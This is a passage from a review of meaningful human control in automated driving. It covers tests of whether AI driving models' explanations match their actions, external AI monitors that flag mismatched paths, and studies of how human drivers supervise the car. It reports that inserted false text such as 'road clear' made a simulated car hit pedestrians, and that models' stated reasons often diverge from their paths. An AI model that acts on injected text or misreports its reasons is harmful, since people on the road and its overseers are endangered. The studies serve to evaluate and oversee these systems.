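Every effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001) except that of following time (p = 0.70). The tests used repeated answers from one model about one picture, so their significance doesn't extend to other roads or models.

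The safety margin changed the decision in a sensible direction. When a car was coming, a vehicle behind made overtaking more likely, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But on the empty road, a vehicle behind had cut overtaking from 77% to 40%. The effect apparently reversed, even though pressure from behind should matter least when a car is coming.

The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely. Under the experts' priorities, a car could ignore the hurry when safety is at stake, but those priorities don't explain why hurry should count against overtaking. Following time made no measurable difference, but this was a weak test of the cyclist's comfort because all three times tested were above 10 seconds, the point at which the researchers say cyclists become uncomfortable.

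The length of the explanation had the largest effect, even though it isn't a reason for or against overtaking. In the second round, answers with no length limit also took too long to generate, at about 17 to 20 seconds. An oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed or hit something by then. The researchers therefore used short explanations, which took about 4 to 6 seconds, for a trial with a moving car in CARLA. The simulated car overtook the cyclist when the road was empty and stayed behind when another car was coming.

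### The limits of testing from outside

GPT-4.1 meets part of the tracking condition, because its decisions changed when the prompt stated reasons. The researchers set out to test whether reasons "causally influence" decisions but later claim only systematic associations. This seems too modest in one respect. They changed only the prompt and got different answers, so the prompt caused the difference. But they don't know whether the model used the added text as reasons or as a cue to break the rule.

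The test also doesn't show that a model would notice a reason without being told about it. The test supplied facts as text, such as that a vehicle was behind or that a collision was 3.4 seconds away, but on the road a model would have to detect them itself. Since the picture never changed in the main experiment, the model could have ignored it and still produced the same regression results. It might do well in the test by relying on cues that wouldn't work on the road, like the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

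The test also does not show that the explanation produced the decision. The researchers checked 360 explanations from the second round, and all of them acknowledged the ban on crossing the line. The model acknowledged the ban whether it then chose to overtake or to stay behind, so the acknowledgement shows little about how much the law affected the decision.

### Editing the explanation and watching the path

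Manalu and colleagues directly tested the connection between a model's explanations and its actions. They changed the meaning of the reasons the model had written, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had it generate a new path from the same images. Since any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

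Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, or 19% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Deleting their reasons or replacing them with filler had, on average, about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing the meaning had about 3%.

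A car should rely mostly on what its cameras detect, so a low percentage is not necessarily a fault unless the manufacturer presents the text as the reason for the manoeuvre.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased from the images whichever object a model had named as important, such as a stopped lorry. In every case they examined, the new explanations no longer treated the object as present. This is some evidence that the three models tested can notice a reason unprompted, which the Delft test couldn't show. The new path didn't always match the new explanation. The researchers give examples of this but not a rate.

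When AutoVLA's explanation mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its explanation in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss.

That last result probably exaggerates the problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a path that ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, although the explanation said to nudge left. The road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to its lane. A test that checks only where the path ends could count this as a contradiction.

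Yu and colleagues had reviewers use the video and the shape of the road to judge 150 explanations and their paths from Alpamayo 1.5. The reviewers rejected 50 explanations, mostly because the images didn't support them. In one case, the "lead vehicle" was in the next lane. Of the 100 acceptable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so the rates may not hold for ordinary driving. Still, a mismatch rate of about a quarter seems more believable for this model than a rate of more than half.

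### When the explanation is in charge

Even perfect agreement between a model's explanations and its actions wouldn't prove that the explanations affect the actions. A red light could lead a model to write "slow down" and, separately, to brake. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something like this in ORION, whose stated intentions matched its actions better than the Alpamayo models' intentions matched theirs in most of the simulated scenes.

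Researchers took an explanation that had made the driving model ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. The explanation shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, nearly twice as much as the real explanation.

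Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left the vehicle 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then placed a real obstacle in the simulation and inserted text claiming that the road was clear. The vehicle stopped every time without this text, but with it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car.

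Because the Alpamayo models learned from real roads rather than CARLA's graphics, Nguyen and colleagues regard the size of these effects as an upper limit. The direction of the effects is still a problem for anyone who hopes that faithful explanations will secure human control. Tracking requires a car to respond to the pedestrian rather than to a sentence about the pedestrian. A car that brakes for people but explains itself badly therefore satisfies tracking better than one that faithfully acts on a false sentence, though engineers will find the first car's behavior harder to explain.

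### Changing the instructions

The easiest way to fix a model that ignores a reason is to put the reason in its instructions. The Delft experiment is the clearest evidence that this can work, since GPT-4.1 went from no overtakes to 30 out of 30 without retraining. This approach worked much less well for the smallest model, and limiting the length of the answer could undo the improvement.

Text can also correct a driving model while it runs. On one simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials after its explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced those explanations with text about accelerating, it finished the route every time. But text about accelerating had also made the car hit pedestrians, so a designer who makes a model follow text more closely has to be sure that the text is true.

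### Training on preferences and on better explanations

In preference training, people compare two outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. For a car, they might compare two ways of passing a cyclist. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) mention this kind of training for the reasoning of language models. For driving, they instead trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether an explanation fits the scene, whether its steps follow from one another, and whether the path fits the explanation. They then rewarded the driving model for explanations that scored well.

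Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths had often improved while the explanations stayed the same or got worse, which gave the researchers a reason not to reward good paths alone. Training with Pinocchio's rewards improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method of aligning explanations and by 18% over training on path error alone. In artificial scenes with rare hazards, the model responded to changes 1.6 times as much as an existing model did. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still write perfectly consistent explanations while computing its path some other way.

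This is evidence for rewarding consistency, not for training on human preferences about driving. The results of preference training would also depend on whom developers ask. If they asked the survey participants who put a car's occupants first, the car would learn to give cyclists less weight than the experts thought right.

Other researchers try to improve the explanations that models learn from. People or programs often write these after seeing what the driver did, which makes rationalisation more likely. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) proposes hiding the future path until the model has made its decision, then using the path to check that decision. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), the explanations come from the internal record of a rule-based planner, so they describe what determined the path in the training example.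 The trained model could still learn to produce the explanation and the path separately.

### Checking the path from outside

An external check examines each path before the car drives it, without changing the driving model. Yu and colleagues built one that gives another AI model the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane, and asks whether the explanation matches the path. The best version, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, it caught 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching pairs.

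The check also flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths. A simpler monitor that looked for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged four and raised more false alarms. However, people had already removed the unreliable explanations from this test, which nobody could do in a moving car. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, 5 of 15 unsafe paths matched their explanations, and the check can't be expected to catch such paths.

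A check that ignores the explanation and applies rules to the path avoids this weakness. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on what a driving model does still come mainly from rule-based programs outside it. Suryana's supervisory layer could in principle do a similar job, since its scores need only a path and the positions of nearby people. However, its simulations used a conventional planner, so there is no evidence yet of how it would work with a learned one.

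An external check has better evidence behind it than new instructions or retraining as a way to stop individual dangerous paths, but the car still needs a sensible response to each alarm. The best version of Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe paths, and Alpamayo 1.5 plans ten times a second, so false alarms could be frequent. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, and passing the alarms to a human would help only if that person could judge them in time.

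## What drivers can understand and do while supervising

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. A level 2 car needs somebody able to act all the time, even when no alarm sounds. The tracing condition also requires at least one person to understand the car and their own responsibility for what it does.

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) looks for such a person in three crashes: the 2016 collision between a Tesla and a lorry, the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and a 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. In Tempe, Uber's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and with 1.3 seconds left it determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the system could not alert the operator that braking was necessary. She was distracted and reacted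 less than a second before the impact.

The researchers conclude that neither the drivers nor the designers met the tracing condition. The drivers should have known that people would blame them for a crash, but they could not monitor the car well enough and probably misjudged how well they would react. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits and warned drivers about them, but many companies have used such warnings to shield themselves from blame. The researchers take this as a sign that the designers didn't fully recognise their own responsibility. But a company may issue a warning because it expects blame. Whether the designers fail the condition therefore depends on whether it requires them to accept responsibility or only to foresee that others will hold them responsible.

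The paper extends its conclusion to all cars from level 1 to level 3. Three crashes are little evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since they became famous because supervision had failed.

### Scoring the people behind a car

A simple pass or fail doesn't help an engineer compare two designs, so the Delft group also developed a scorecard for tracing. It appears to come from Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe how it works:

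1. List everyone who might have some control over the car, and rate each of them on four aspects using a six-point scale.
2. Keep only the highest rating for each aspect.
3. Go through the aspects in order, and replace each rating with the lowest one so far.
4. Use the last number as the final score.

The results are for a dual-mode car, which a person or the software can drive. The scores are out of 5, so the scale presumably starts at 0.

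| Aspect | Score |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something operates the car | 5 |
| A human is involved | 4 |
| That person understands the system and can use it | 2 |
| That person understands their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

The final score is 2, the lowest of the individual scores, because good steering can't make up for a driver's poor understanding of the car. The average, 3.25, would have looked respectable even though nobody understands the car well.

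Who may receive a rating is less clear. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that the highest rating comes from all *human* agents, but then attribute the 5 and the 4 to the automation. Related papers partly explain this. In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) say that operational control can belong to "human and non-human agents alike", whereas tracing requires a person. The analysis of the three crashes likewise treats the automation as having operational control, but lists only drivers and designers as people who might have meaningful human control. Giving the automation a 5 for operating the car is consistent with these papers, but giving it a 4 for human involvement is not.

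Excluding the automation altogether would create another problem, because every car that drives itself would fail. Nobody operates such a car, so the first aspect would score close to 0, and the minimum rule would keep the final score that low. Yet the theory is supposed to allow for control by people who never touch the wheel.

A more serious flaw in the minimum rule is that the highest ratings can come from different people. Suppose an engineer gets 5 for understanding the car and 1 for recognising their responsibility, while the driver gets 2 and 5. The scorecard uses both 5s, so the car can get full marks, even though tracing requires one person who both understands the car and recognises their responsibility. These are split in much the same way between the manufacturer and the buyer in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of failed tracing.

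A better rule would find each person's lower rating first and then take the best of those:

- scorecard: min(highest understanding, highest responsibility) = min(5, 5) = 5
- alternative: max(engineer's lower rating, driver's lower rating) = max(1, 2) = 2

The alternative can never give a higher result than the scorecard, and it gives a lower one whenever no single person has both qualities to the required degree.

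The minimum also hides progress. If the dual-mode car's designers raised the last rating from 2 to 5, the final score would still be 2 because of the rating before it. For the same reason, the last 2 in the table may not be the original rating. A team using the scorecard should publish every person's ratings along with the final score.

### Why watching is harder than driving

The low score for understanding and using the system is partly because drivers lack knowledge, which they can acquire. Inattention is harder to fix. Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. A driver supervising a good level 2 car is also watching for rare signals.

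The research that Calvert and colleagues review for their crash analysis suggests that drivers who only monitor the vehicle become less aware of the traffic around them. Having too little to do also temporarily reduces how much they can cope with, so they react late or incoherently when something happens. The researchers stress that drivers don't entirely choose this. Telling them to concentrate may therefore have little effect, even on those who want to.

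In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". One is that operators need their skills when the automation fails but lose them through lack of practice, and the better the automation is, the less practice they get. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) points out that in cars, the software also takes over the wrong tasks first. Assistance systems help with accelerating and braking, which most drivers already do well, long before they can manage the harder parts of driving.

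Automation may also weaken a driver's sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. A driver who is steering can constantly feel that they are moving the car, while one who is supervising can go an hour without affecting it. The supervising driver could plausibly start to feel like a passenger, although a weaker sense of agency doesn't by itself show that they would react more slowly.

### Counting what each level demands

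Heikoop and colleagues tried to count what drivers must be able to do at each SAE level. They sorted driving behaviour into three types defined by the engineer Jens Rasmussen:

- Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, such as an experienced driver's gear changes.
- Rule-based behaviour follows a remembered rule, such as who goes first at a junction.
- Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as the first time a car skids.

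Their baseline was a person who had just passed a European driving test. They took 128 skills from a list by a working group on driving tests, 254 rules from the Vienna Convention, and 65 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour from advanced driving courses. They estimated how many of these a driver would still need with automation, and how many new ones automation would add.

| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
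|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | 0 or unknown |
| 5 | 0–39 | 0–29 | Probably 0 |

Level 2 spares the driver 14 skills and four rules but adds 16 knowledge-based behaviours. Most of the additions concern supervising, such as understanding who is doing what and judging when it is safe to do something else. By this count, a level 2 driver has slightly more to master in unfamiliar situations, where people are least practised, than an ordinary driver does.

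The largest mismatch is at level 3. If the automation works almost everywhere, the driver normally needs only 43 skills. Under the SAE standard, however, they are still expected to take over when the car signals them to, and they may then need all 128, including 85 they might not have used for months. Heikoop and colleagues call this reliance on the human "misplaced".

The mismatch depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is why the table gives ranges. A driver whose level 3 system works only in traffic jams still drives the rest of the way and keeps using most of those skills. A driver whose car handles nearly every road gets much less practice, so a wider ODD can make the driver a worse backup.

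The counts show the direction of the problem better than its size. Checking the oil and braking smoothly each count as one skill, although only braking can prevent a collision. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't weight the items or test the framework on drivers, and the figures for the highest levels are partly speculation. Their conclusion is still useful for tracing. They argue that as the driver's knowledge and skills decline, designers or control-room operators become better candidates for responsibility, so responsibility has to move with the driving task.

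### What the driving examiners advised

The Delft project also held a group discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise. The examiners thought manufacturers were introducing driver assistance improperly, because nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure buyers understood it. They also worried about "automation surprise", when a car does something its driver didn't expect.

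The group disagreed about training. Some doubted that people could learn these tasks and thought drivers shouldn't bear the responsibility for now. Others preferred drivers to learn through experience, but then somebody has to be responsible for the car while its driver is still learning. The group urged manufacturers to make assistance intuitive, easy and fun. It opposed making monitoring a key task for drivers or adding it to driving lessons, because monitoring takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has.

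Eleven people from one country can't establish how well drivers monitor automated cars. But examiners regularly see what ordinary people manage to learn, so their doubts deserve some weight. Taken literally, their advice rules out most level 2 driving, because the human's role at that level is to supervise constantly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues don't go that far, and conclude that people should seriously try to train drivers to work with automated cars.

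### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, studied what supervision is like for people who do it regularly. They analysed 99 of 103 existing interviews with people who had access to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a level 2 system despite its name. A program searched the transcripts for places where a word about driving, such as "brake", appeared within 20 words of one about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

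The following totals combine accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane. They count mentions, not drivers.

| Driver's feeling | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The car's behavior matched its drivers' reasons most often when it kept to a lane (20 of 23 mentions) and least often when it accelerated (3 of 17). Its braking matched their reasons in 28 of 63 mentions. One driver praised the car for braking faster than they could have when the vehicle in front stopped suddenly.

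In all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. This is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because the same few sentences were often used to judge both. For example, a complaint that the car braked too hard and frightened the driver counts as both a mismatch and a feeling of danger.

The 13 cases in which drivers felt safe despite a mismatch are more informative. Some drivers felt safe because they were ready to correct the car. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others felt safe because they thought the car's decisions were better than their own. One described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Only the first attitude prepares drivers to intervene when the car is wrong.

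*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) later used the same interviews to study four safety features. The researchers compared the drivers' descriptions of each feature with Tesla's own and noted whether the drivers felt safe. For blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, more than 80% of mentions were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They prevented some crashes, but drivers also described the systems missing debris on the road and "phantom braking", when the car brakes for no apparent reason.

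A feature could also work as Tesla intended and still make its driver uneasy, for example by passing too close to parked cars. No driver in the interviews felt positive about a feature that had failed, but drivers can only describe failures they noticed. A driver looking at a phone when the car failed to detect an obstacle in the next lane would have nothing to report and might call the system excellent.

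### Whether the drivers were fit to supervise

The 2025 analysis also assessed tracing. It treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's instructions do so, and it took its criteria from those instructions:

- knowledge, meaning that drivers stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel;
- capability, meaning that they can correct the car;
- moral awareness, meaning that they remain responsible for operating it.

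Suryana and colleagues report that tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed safety instructions, how confident they were, and whether they were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta. This is useful evidence about drivers' habits but only a partial test of tracing. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing anything about the car's limits. Starting from Tesla's instructions also assumes that the driver is the right person to hold responsible, which an assessment of tracing should establish.

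Some of the interviews raise doubts about drivers' ability to take over, which the positive ratings don't reflect. One driver valued the blind spot display because they had no peripheral vision on the right side, and said that the interstate through Atlanta was too frightening to drive without Autopilot. The study counts both comments as successes for the car, and they do show how automation can help people travel. But a level 2 driver has to be able to take over at any moment, including on that interstate. This person was responsible for a drive that they doubted they could manage, which is a problem under the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability.

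However, several drivers reasonably argued that they could look further ahead for hazards because they no longer had to make constant small corrections to stay in the lane. If so, automation might improve some kinds of monitoring while weakening others. Interviews can't settle this, since people don't know what they failed to see. Another driver said they paid less attention to their lane position because they trusted the car to handle it. That may be harmless for an hour and then matter a great deal, as it did when one participant's car stayed in a turning lane and drove straight on.

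The participants were probably better informed than most owners. The researchers recruited them through Tesla groups on social media. Tesla had selected Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores and warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". If even these drivers followed the instructions inconsistently, ordinary buyers are unlikely to do better.

### Feeling responsible and feeling in danger

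Suryana's 2026 dissertation includes these interviews and adds driving simulator experiments. Recordings of what drivers did captured some aspects of tracking at particular moments, but could not show whether tracing held. For example, a sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but not whether the driver understands the car or feels responsible for it.

According to one of the propositions that accompany the dissertation, the only way to keep an operator feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Suryana offers the propositions for debate, and this one refers to the two chapters based on interviews, not to the simulator experiments.

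Some of the interviews fit the claim. The driver who expected sudden braking kept a foot ready, while the one who trusted the car to stay in its lane paid less attention to it. But they don't show that a sense of danger is the only thing that can make drivers feel responsible. People can feel responsible for things that don't frighten them, as a parent does for a sleeping child. A driver may feel responsible because of a promise, a licence or concern for the passengers.

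The claim is also hard to reconcile with safety. As a car improves, its driver has less reason to feel in danger. A manufacturer could preserve the feeling by leaving faults in the car, which would hurt people, or by giving unnecessary warnings, which drivers would learn to ignore. The interviewed drivers already found false collision warnings annoying. People also can't keep up a constant watch for danger. A frightened driver may feel fully responsible but still be unable to stop the car in time.

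If Suryana is right, the claim works better as an argument against relying on human supervisors than as a guide to designing for them. A more modest version seems reasonable, which is that drivers should know which situations their car handles badly, so that they become more careful when one is approaching.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the Florida Keys crash, a jury had to divide responsibility between George McGee, the driver who had stopped supervising, and Tesla, which had relied on him to supervise. The jury assigned 33% to Tesla and the rest to McGee.

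The verdict is under appeal, and the attorneys general of three states have called for its reversal. The case therefore doesn't yet establish how courts will treat similar crashes.

Research on vigilance partly supports the victims' side. It explains why a driver's attention drifts during a long, uneventful trip, so any company that sells a level 2 car can foresee inattention. It doesn't explain as well why a driver would take his eyes off the road to reach for a phone. The manufacturers' association that objects to punishing carmakers for reckless driving therefore has a stronger argument about a driver who reaches for a phone than about one who fails to notice a stop sign.

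People may also blame drivers too much. Suryana and colleagues cite several studies in which people held drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately responsible, even when the system's limitations had left them little chance to respond. McGee had more chance to respond, so his share of the blame is plausible, but it would be a poor precedent for judging a driver whose car swerved without warning.

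The jury's percentages add up to 100, so a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Tracing has no such trade-off, because Tesla's engineers could understand the system and accept responsibility for it without making McGee any less responsible for watching the road. If the victims' account is correct, Tesla needed to do more to correct drivers' beliefs about Autopilot before the crash, which dividing damages afterwards cannot do.

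### What training, names and clear limits can repair

Training can correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about a car. The Tesla interviews already suggest some lessons: the cameras may miss debris, low sun can blind them, and the car may brake for no reason or stay in a lane that is about to become a turning lane. A driver who knows this can take over early or leave the system off. However, the examiners complained that nobody is responsible for teaching it.

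Training can also preserve skills if drivers regularly practise without automation. Heikoop and colleagues object that such practice defeats the purpose of automating the car. That seems too pessimistic for level 2, since an owner can drive some trips manually and still use the automation on long motorway journeys. It would be harder to persuade the owner of a car that can drive itself almost everywhere to practise manual driving.

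The Delft researchers hoped to adapt training and warnings to each driver's personality, but there is little to base this on yet. In their survey of 120 people, trust in automated driving was about the same across personality types, although highly conscientious women reported somewhat more trust.

Drivers can't meet some demands, however well they are trained. In a truck platoon, lorries follow each other very closely because they exchange information by radio and can brake almost simultaneously. The systems that Calvert and colleagues examined still expected drivers in the following lorries to monitor and take over if necessary. A driver who needs a second to react can't safely manage a gap that depends on the lorry reacting faster than that.

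Product names can mislead buyers before they read any instructions. "Full Self-Driving" suggests that the driver has nothing to do, while Tesla warns that the driver must pay constant attention. A more accurate name would remove this contradiction and might help somebody who has never seen the warning. But the interviewed drivers had received the warning and some still didn't follow it, so a new name probably wouldn't help much with people who already know they should be watching.

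Limits work better when the car enforces them. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to motorways, McGee's car would not have been steering itself towards a junction with a stop sign. He might still have reached for his phone, but he would have had a much stronger reason to wait. Drivers don't have to remember exceptions when the car enforces the limit, and a regulator can check it before the car goes on sale. An enforced limit doesn't help with failures inside the permitted conditions, such as debris on a motorway, so the driver still has to watch the road. Cameras that monitor the driver can help keep them attentive, but can't restore lost skills.

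Calvert and colleagues mention two proposals that are more radical in their analysis of the three crashes. Some researchers would ban any level of automation that needs an immediate response from the driver. Others would always keep drivers physically involved in driving, because they think monitoring alone will never be enough.

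## Steering feedback and displays that show intentions

Keeping drivers physically involved usually means leaving their hands on a steering wheel that the automation can also turn. Information then passes both ways through the wheel. If a car moves left within its lane because there is a cyclist ahead, the driver can feel the wheel turning but can't feel why. A driver who has seen the cyclist will probably let it turn, while one who hasn't may pull it back. The software can measure that pull, but the measurement doesn't show whether the driver missed the cyclist or noticed an oncoming lorry.

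An interface therefore has to convey what the car is about to do, what it is reacting to, how far drivers can rely on it, and who is steering. The car also needs to detect what the driver wants, preferably before the driver has to take over.

### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote that a person and a computer share control if they work on a task at the same time, and trade control if they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. A warning light doesn't count as shared control, because the driver still does all the steering. One car can combine shared and traded control, for example by sharing the steering while cruise control handles the speed.

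Haptic shared control, in which driver and automation both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, works roughly like this:

1. The software plans a path and calculates the steering needed to follow it.
2. A motor pushes the steering wheel in that direction with limited force.
3. The driver feels the push and can go along with it, add to it or resist it.
4. The front wheels follow the steering wheel, whose position depends on both forces.
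5. If the driver relaxes, the motor brings the car back towards the planned path.

The driver can override the motor by pushing harder, and the automation stays on while they do. Designers decide how hard the driver has to push. Some systems push so strongly that a driver can hardly overcome them, so sharing control doesn't guarantee that the human has final control over the steering.

In traded control, full steering authority passes back and forth. Researchers at Delft later tested a version that works as follows:

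1. The automation steers alone.
2. If the driver applies a torque (turning force) of more than 0.2 newton-metres, the automation's authority drops to zero and the driver steers alone.
3. Once the driver's torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the motor gradually takes over again, unless the driver intervenes.

On a steering wheel of ordinary size, 0.2 newton-metres is about the torque from a 100-gram bar of chocolate hanging from the rim, so overriding the car takes almost no effort. But a driver who relaxes for a second returns control of the steering to the car, whether or not they meant to. Other traded systems override the driver. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, can brake on its own when a collision is less than a second away.

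### When driver and car disagree

De Winter and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate, based on debates they had held in their lectures over ten years. Abbink defends shared control. He argues that drivers who constantly feel what the automation is doing learn its limits and can correct it without switching it off. He compares this to riding a horse, where rider and animal get to know each other through the forces between them. He relies partly on a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the automation drove off it.

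De Winter replies that sensors seldom fail at such a bad moment, and that shared control helps little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, it reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but people also drove nearly 8 km/h faster. When the driver steers as the software would, the force can be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. When the two steer differently, for example because the car starts to overtake and the driver would rather stay behind, the driver has to steer against the force.

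De Winter also discusses an experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian. Shared control led to a substantial number of collisions even when the automation was steering correctly, because the drivers had to steer correctly too. He estimates how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation is right in 99% of them and steers into oncoming traffic in the rest:

- 10 if the automation steers alone;
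- 55 if it shares control and pushes hard;
- 228 if it shares control and pushes gently.

The estimate leaves out cases where a car swerves for an emergency that doesn't exist. The 99% is an assumption, and much of the disagreement is about that number. Shared control helps when the driver has seen something the car missed, but hurts when the car is right and the driver is slow.

Petermeijer tries to settle the debate by hypothesizing that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can give plenty of notice before it needs help, while shared control suits moderately complex roads, where it is hard to predict what the car will get wrong. He also warns that a driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else.

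Abbink would choose between shared and traded control based on who is responsible for the car's mistakes. He would use shared control as long as drivers are responsible, and traded control once manufacturers accept responsibility. This fits the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, provided that shared control keeps drivers able to intervene.

### Twenty-four drivers and a missed motorcyclist

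George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two arrangements in a simulator at Delft. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. They drove along a two-lane country road and overtook slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane in gaps between oncoming vehicles. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake or accelerate.

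After four practice runs, each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order. Each trial lasted about 103 seconds. In every automated trial, the automation followed a prerecorded path that led towards a motorcyclist, as if the sensors had failed to detect them. This is a silent failure, an error that the system neither detects nor announces. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away. The researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects wrongly and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

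They made eight predictions about how shared control would change drivers' behavior, and four held. In the table, a positive difference means the value was higher with traded control.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Difference in standard deviations | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 | Yes |
| Highest steering torque | Lower | 0.57 | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | −0.35 | Yes |
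| Number of takeovers | More | −1.37 | Yes |
| Conflict between driver's and motor's torque | Less | −0.10 | No |
| Steering reversals | Fewer | 0.00 | No |
| Jerkiness of the car's movement | Less | −0.10 | No |
| Distance from the automation's path | More | −0.10 | No |

George and colleagues suggest that shared control keeps drivers more engaged. The two largest differences, in takeovers and reaction times, are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers measured them differently in each mode. Under traded control, a takeover meant that the driver had pushed hard enough to switch the automation off. Under shared control, each new moment of opposing forces counted as a takeover. A driver who nudged the wheel five times would therefore have made five "takeovers" under shared control, but perhaps only one long takeover under traded control. Reaction times also came from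 a different signal in each mode.

Peak torque and time to collision don't have this problem. The torque result is solid (p < 0.001). Time to collision matters more for the motorcyclist, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.03), and the result would not stay significant after a strict correction for testing eight predictions.

### Drivers' feelings about control

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10: they had enough control, the car understood their intentions, they understood its behaviour, both were working towards the same goal, they felt responsible, they felt safe, and they trusted the car. The first five came from three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. The researchers left out the other property, the moral operational design domain (ODD), because it was the same in both modes.

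They also made 15 predictions about links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. Only one held. The more the driver's torque and the motor's torque opposed each other, the less the driver felt understood (p = 0.001). This result would remain significant even after a strict correction for 15 tests. Of the other 14 links, 13 were not statistically significant.

In the remaining result, slower reactions went with higher ratings for control (p = 0.014), although the researchers had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control. Perhaps drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. But their statistical model already allows for differences between the modes, so the link is between reaction times and ratings within a mode, where complacency could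 still be the explanation. The researchers also suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which the driver barely notices, while a late one needs a large correction that feels more like being in charge.

Both explanations are speculative, and this result wouldn't remain significant under the strict correction. Still, steering away late from a motorcyclist isn't a sign of good control, so designers shouldn't rely on drivers' own sense of how much control they have.

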